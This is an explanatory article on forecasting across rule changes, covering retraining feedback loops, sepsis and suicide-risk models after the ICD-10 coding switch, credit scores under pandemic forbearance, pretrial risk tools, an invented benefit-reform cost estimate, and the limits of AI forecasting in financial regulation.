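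Retraining on all past data works better than retraining on only the latest round. In a similar simulation in the 2020 paper, it cut the error in use from 3,961 to 4.4 in three rounds, and after 100 rounds the error was within 9% of the robust rule's. But outside a simulation, the large errors in the early rounds would affect real people. Starting from a robust rule avoided the largest errors, even when its costs were badly estimated. The error was 10.8 at first and 2.5 after two rounds of retraining.

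Even when retraining converges, the result may be a bad rule. Suppose 4% of a bank's customers default at its lowest interest rate, and for each percentage point of default it predicts, the bank charges enough extra interest to raise the actual default rate by 0.8 points. If it predicts 4%, 7.2% of customers default. If it then predicts 7.2%, 9.8% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 20%, where they match the actual default rate. A bank whose customers default 20% of the time at any interest rate would have the same records at that point. Retraining on those records can't show whether the interest rate is causing defaults, but lending to some randomly chosen customers at the lowest rate can.

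*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues leaves out the case where nobody uses the model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. Retraining a stable model changes almost nothing, whether introducing it did good or harm.

Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites work showing that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely too much on its predictions and it later trains on the data it influenced. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove limits on how well a model can generalise when its predictions affect the people in its data, the wider population, or both. In their worst case, people in the data fulfil the predictions while the population does the opposite. They find a trade-off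 between changing the world with predictions and learning from it, but also show that retraining on the distorted data can improve the guarantees on generalisation. They illustrate these limits with real data on job training places that predictions helped to assign.

Retraining also has to start again whenever something else changes. Suppose the restaurant inspectors have settled on a stable prediction of 20%, and the city then raises its fines, so that each additional point in the prediction reduces the violation rate by 0.8 points instead of 0.5. The new stable rate is 16.7%, but the city doesn't reach it right away. It predicts 20% and the actual rate is 14%, then it predicts 14% and the actual rate is 18.8%, and in the fourth year its prediction is still off by 3 points. The problem is harder for the advertising platforms that retrain on a week of rivals' bids, because their rivals are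 retraining too.

People trying to game a predictor may also need only one gap between updates to exploit it. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 news report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took \$30,000 in one day and vanished.

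## What should a public body check before trusting a forecast across a rule change?

Retraining can repair a predictor only after the new rule has produced some data, but a public body usually has to choose the rule before then. The body can still check a lot using the text of the new rule and the old records.

### List what changes, including the records

An agency can start by going through a reform clause by clause. A clause that changes a payment has a mechanical effect, and it can also have behavioural and entry effects if people notice it. A clause that changes a form or a code may break the predictor even if nobody's behaviour changes, because the predictor's inputs come from the records.

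On 1 October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes that describe patients' diagnoses. The new version has nearly 5 times as many diagnosis codes and groups conditions differently, according to the CDC's guide to the change, *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*.

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied how well predictors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, perform over time. Epic and Dascena sell such predictors but don't publish the models, so the researchers built neural network replicas from the companies' lists of inputs. They trained the replicas on intensive care patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years. They scored each replica by the chance that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis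 above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Inputs | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's list (vital signs and age) | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

Epic's list includes nine conditions, such as diabetes, that the network detected from their old codes, which stopped appearing after the switch. The network without these conditions was at first almost as accurate as the one with them, and much more accurate by the end.

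The codes don't explain all of the loss, since a simpler model, a logistic regression, lost about 0.08 with or without them. Doctors had also begun to take fewer samples for microbiology tests in a patient's first hours. The standard definition of sepsis depends on when doctors order such tests, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. The experiment left out any retraining a hospital might have done.

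The same switch did little harm to another set of models, which predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within 90 days of a visit. Researchers at seven US health systems had fitted them to records from 2009 to 2015. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (2021) tested them on 6.4 million visits after the switch, and they scored 0.86, compared with 0.85 originally. They probably still worked because their inputs were broad categories, such as "anxiety disorder in the past five years", which an analyst can fill in from either version of the codes.

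The models' percentages were less reliable than their rankings. For the riskiest half a percent of mental health visits, the models predicted that 17.4% would be followed by a suicide attempt, but 12.0% were. The scores of separate models for suicide deaths fell from 0.86 and 0.83 to about 0.80, although the switch did not affect how states record those deaths. The researchers suspect that deaths were too rare for the models to fit well, or that doctors' wider use of a depression questionnaire changed what a recorded answer implies.

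Training on more than one version of the rules also helps. *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) reports that models trained to assign medical codes to clinical documents under one version of the coding system do not transfer to another, and that training on several versions improves predictions, especially for rare codes. An eleventh version of the coding system is on its way.

### Hold out a past change

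Developers usually test a medical model on patients set aside at random from all years. On that test the network with Epic's full list scored 0.787, because its training data included both versions of the codes. An agency should instead train the model on the years before a past rule change and test it on the years after. If the predictor is a language model, the rule change must also be recent enough that the model's training text doesn't contain the result.

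The past rule change used to test a model should resemble the planned one. A model that stayed accurate when diagnosis codes changed may not stay accurate when hospitals are paid in a new way, because new payment rules give doctors and managers reasons to act differently. If the records contain no comparable change, the forecast depends on theory, and the agency should tell decision-makers so.

The suicide study also checked whether a change in its database's definitions had affected the models' scores. It rebuilt the 2009–2015 records with the current definitions and scored the models again. The results were nearly identical, which ruled out the database change as a cause of the later decline. An agency that plans to change a form can run a similar check in advance by recording a few thousand cases on both the old and new versions.

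### Name what the forecast holds fixed

Every forecast across a rule change relies on something staying constant. The agency should list each quantity the forecast holds constant, with evidence that it stayed the same through an earlier change. Boston's school forecasters could eventually provide that evidence for parents' preferences. Two American cases show how easily people overlook these assumptions.

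Credit scoring treats an account marked "current" as belonging to someone who is paying. In March 2020 the CARES Act let many Americans pause payments on mortgages and student loans (forbearance). It also required lenders to report an account as current during the pause if the borrower had been up to date beforehand. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reported that some borrowers who had already fallen behind also showed up as current.

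Federal Reserve Board economists Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that credit scores rose most among people with the lowest scores. In that group, recorded arrears fell most on mortgages and student loans, where forbearance was mandatory. They concluded that forbearance had largely caused the rise and had probably made payment history a less reliable sign of risk. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, attributed the rise mainly to people using less of their credit card limits.

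A lender needs to know which explanation is right. If the reporting rule raised the scores, they are a poor guide to who will repay once the pauses end. If people paid down their cards, some of the improvement was real. Goodman and colleagues did not measure whether the scores became worse at predicting default, which would be the direct test.

Lenders were already adapting their underwriting models in the spring of 2020, according to FinRegLab's *Disaster Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020). VantageScore adjusted its scoring algorithm because so many accounts now carried forbearance codes, according to National Mortgage News' *Coronavirus still a threat to credit scores despite congressional relief*. Lenders also seem to have discounted the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that the share of low-scoring applicants who got new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed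 low.

Pretrial risk scores treat a different quantity as constant, the rate at which people with a given score commit new crimes. Judges use the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Koepke and Robinson write in *Danger Ahead* that legislators in all fifty US states had changed their pretrial systems within five years, and that many places had made such scores central to reform. But the scores come from data on people released under earlier rules and with different support.

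The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, flags some defendants as likely to commit a violent crime. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), reports that police rearrested between 8.6% and 11% of flagged people on a violent charge within six months of release. In Chicago, fewer than 1% of released defendants with the flag faced new violent charges, according to The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray*. That was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training documents.

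This gap doesn't show that bail reform reduced crime. Judges may have kept the most dangerous flagged defendants in jail, and the two figures may cover different lengths of time. But a judge who believed the documents would have overestimated the danger at least tenfold. The public argument in Chicago focused instead on gun possession. The mayor objected that the tool doesn't count it as violent, and the police published the names of people released on bond after being charged with it. A court could keep the tool's ranking of defendants and correct the percentages by regularly replacing them with the rates it observes locally.

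### Put ranges on the decision: an invented case

In this invented example, a country pays €2,000 a year to any household that applies and earns no more than €20,000. The government wants to raise the income limit to €22,000 and has €120 million a year for the change.

An AI model trained on past payments would forecast no extra cost, because no household earning more than €20,000 has ever received the benefit. The agency can do better with tax records, which show 60,000 households earning between €20,000 and €22,000. If 75% of them apply, as eligible households do now, the extra cost is

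$$60{,}000 \times 0.75 \times €2{,}000 = €90 \text{ million}.$$

This mechanical estimate leaves €30 million to spare. It already relies on a guess, because these households have never had a reason to apply. They may need the money less than poorer households do, so the agency allows for a range of 60% to 80%.

The behavioural effect comes from households just above the new limit. A household earning €23,000 could cut its earnings to €22,000, losing €1,000 of pay and gaining €2,000 in benefit. Ignoring tax, the 50,000 households earning between €22,000 and €24,000 would all gain by doing the same. The agency guesses that 5% to 30% of them will do it.

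Of the 500,000 households that already qualify, 125,000 don't apply. News of the reform may prompt 2% to 16% of those 125,000 to start, which is the entry effect.

| Source of extra cost | Households | Share who claim | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly eligible | 60,000 | 60–80% | €72–96 million |
| Cut their earnings to qualify | 50,000 | 5–30% | €5–30 million |
| Already eligible but not claiming | 125,000 | 2–16% | €5–40 million |
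| Total | | | €82–166 million |

The midpoint is €124 million, slightly over budget, and the top of the range is €46 million over. Reaching either end would take three errors in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, a range of €99 million to €149 million is more realistic. But they may well be related, since one television campaign could raise all three shares.

The old records can narrow the estimate in the second row. Suppose the number of households at each income follows a smooth curve except around €20,000. The curve predicts 72,000 households between €20,000 and €22,000, but there are only 60,000, so about 12,000, or one in six, seem to be holding their earnings down to keep the benefit. If one in six of the 50,000 does the same at the new limit, the cost is €17 million. The first-year cost will probably be lower, because people have had years to learn about the old limit.

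The third row has the widest range, and the records don't cover it. The agency could write to 2,000 randomly chosen households that qualify but don't claim. If 10% then apply, the estimate is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points, or €3 million a year nationally. This would be much better evidence than a guess, though a letter isn't the same as a national reform. If close to 16% apply, the government could choose a lower limit. It could also withdraw the benefit gradually as earnings rise, so that no household gains by earning less.

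### Pilot or stage the reform

The agency could go further and raise the limit for a random 5% of households. About 2,500 of them would earn between €22,000 and €24,000. That is enough to estimate what share cut their earnings, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, or €2 million a year.

The pilot would miss effects that occur only when the limit rises for everyone. Employers have no reason to redesign shifts for 5% of households, but they might offer jobs that pay just under €22,000 once the limit applies to all their staff. If 8% cut their earnings in the pilot and 20% do so after the national change, the pilot would underestimate the cost by €12 million, six times its margin of sampling error. A short pilot can also understate the response because few people would rearrange their working lives for a limit that lasts one year.

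Raising the limit for everyone in some randomly chosen districts would catch effects that spread within a district, as the French trial of job-search help did. The agency could also raise the limit nationally to €21,000 and then, a year later, to €22,000. That would give it a year of data on the whole population and a chance to cancel the second increase. But households that expect the second increase may wait for it before cutting their earnings, so the first year's data would still understate how many will do so.

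### Publish the forecast and score its parts

Before the first payment, the agency should publish its forecast, the range and the assumptions, and archive the model with its inputs and code. Suppose the reform then costs €131 million in its first year. The forecast of €124 million looks good, and much better than the mechanical estimate of €90 million. The parts look different:

| Source of extra cost | Midpoint forecast | Actual |
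|---|---|---|
| Newly eligible | €84 million | €78 million |
| Cut their earnings to qualify | €17.5 million | €9 million |
| Already eligible but not claiming | €22.5 million | €44 million |

The entry effect was twice the forecast and outside its range, and errors in the other two rows hid part of the miss. An agency that scored only the total would carry the mistake into its next reform. (It can't identify the households that cut their earnings one by one, but it can estimate their number from the new gap in incomes just above €22,000.)

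If the agency intends its ranges to contain the outcome 80% of the time, it will need forecasts from several reforms to check whether they are the right width. If the width were right, two misses in the first three forecasts would happen only about one time in ten, so that would be a good reason to widen the ranges.

### How much of the forecasting can AI do?

Financial regulators face the same problem with fewer past cases. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) judge each regulatory task by six criteria: whether there is enough data, whether the rules stay fixed, whether the objectives are clear, whether one official could decide alone, whether someone can be held responsible, and how bad a mistake would be.

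| Task | Data | How much the rules change | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Small |
| Banks' everyday risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Very little | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Fully | Severe |
| Global financial crisis | Very rare or missing | Fully | Very severe |

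They expect AI to outperform people in the first two rows and to mislead policymakers in the last two. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43, so forty years of records from all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would contain about 35 crises. Governments also change the rules after each one. In a later paper, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that officials will come to trust AI because it succeeds on easy tasks, and will then rely on it for the hardest ones, where it is least reliable. A central bank should therefore ask for a model's record on past rule changes, however good its routine forecasts are.

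Danielsson and Uthemann take a middle position on the Lucas critique. They think a large learned model should clearly beat the old statistical ones, because governments have tried many policies and the model can learn how people responded to each. They exclude policies missing from the training data, and credit Christopher Sims with making the same point in 1980. Gupta and Imas are more optimistic, though they too limit their claim to policies similar to those already tried. The practical disagreement is over how similar a new policy must be, which an agency can test by holding out a group of past reforms from training and checking the model's forecasts against what happened.

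*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) proposes replacing fixed parameters with simulated people who learn. It describes three ways a fuel tax could cut fuel use by more than its price effect implies. People may take the tax as a sign of hard times and save, they may start to care more about the environment, or their anger may grow into a boycott. In the paper's own model, officials decide how much public money to steal by watching how much others get away with. The simulated government did better when its policy allowed for this, but the same model both assumed the behaviour and judged the policies. The approach still assumes that the way people learn stays constant, and that needs evidence as much as the assumption that their responses stay constant.

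An article by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the most cautious position. Written during the COVID-19 pandemic, it recommends machine learning mainly where new data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths went wrong partly because lockdowns and testing policies kept changing both the number of infections and the figures that went into the models. Most of the forecasts that worked looked only five days ahead, though AI forecasting has improved greatly since then.

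Taken strictly, this advice would rule out AI forecasts for the benefit reform, because the reform is one large decision with no data from the new regime. The government still has to forecast the cost, and a spreadsheet estimate of €90 million also assumes that nobody's behaviour will change. CSET's conditions fit the months after the reform much better, when the government could use an AI model to predict the next month's spending from each week's applications and spot an overspend early.

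Danielsson and Uthemann also propose that, if banks leave lending and trading decisions to AI, a central bank could connect its own system to theirs and ask how they would react to, say, a higher capital requirement, without seeing the banks' data. It could also look for levels of stress at which all the banks' systems would sell at once. Earlier forecasters didn't have this kind of evidence, because they couldn't run a person's decision rule under a law that didn't exist yet.

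Banks would have reason to connect a system that gives reassuring answers, and they would retrain their systems once the rule took effect. Danielsson and Uthemann expect firms to optimise against any regulatory test and suggest keeping the tests' design vague. A central bank could find out how far to trust the answers by recording them before a minor rule change and comparing them with what the banks then did.
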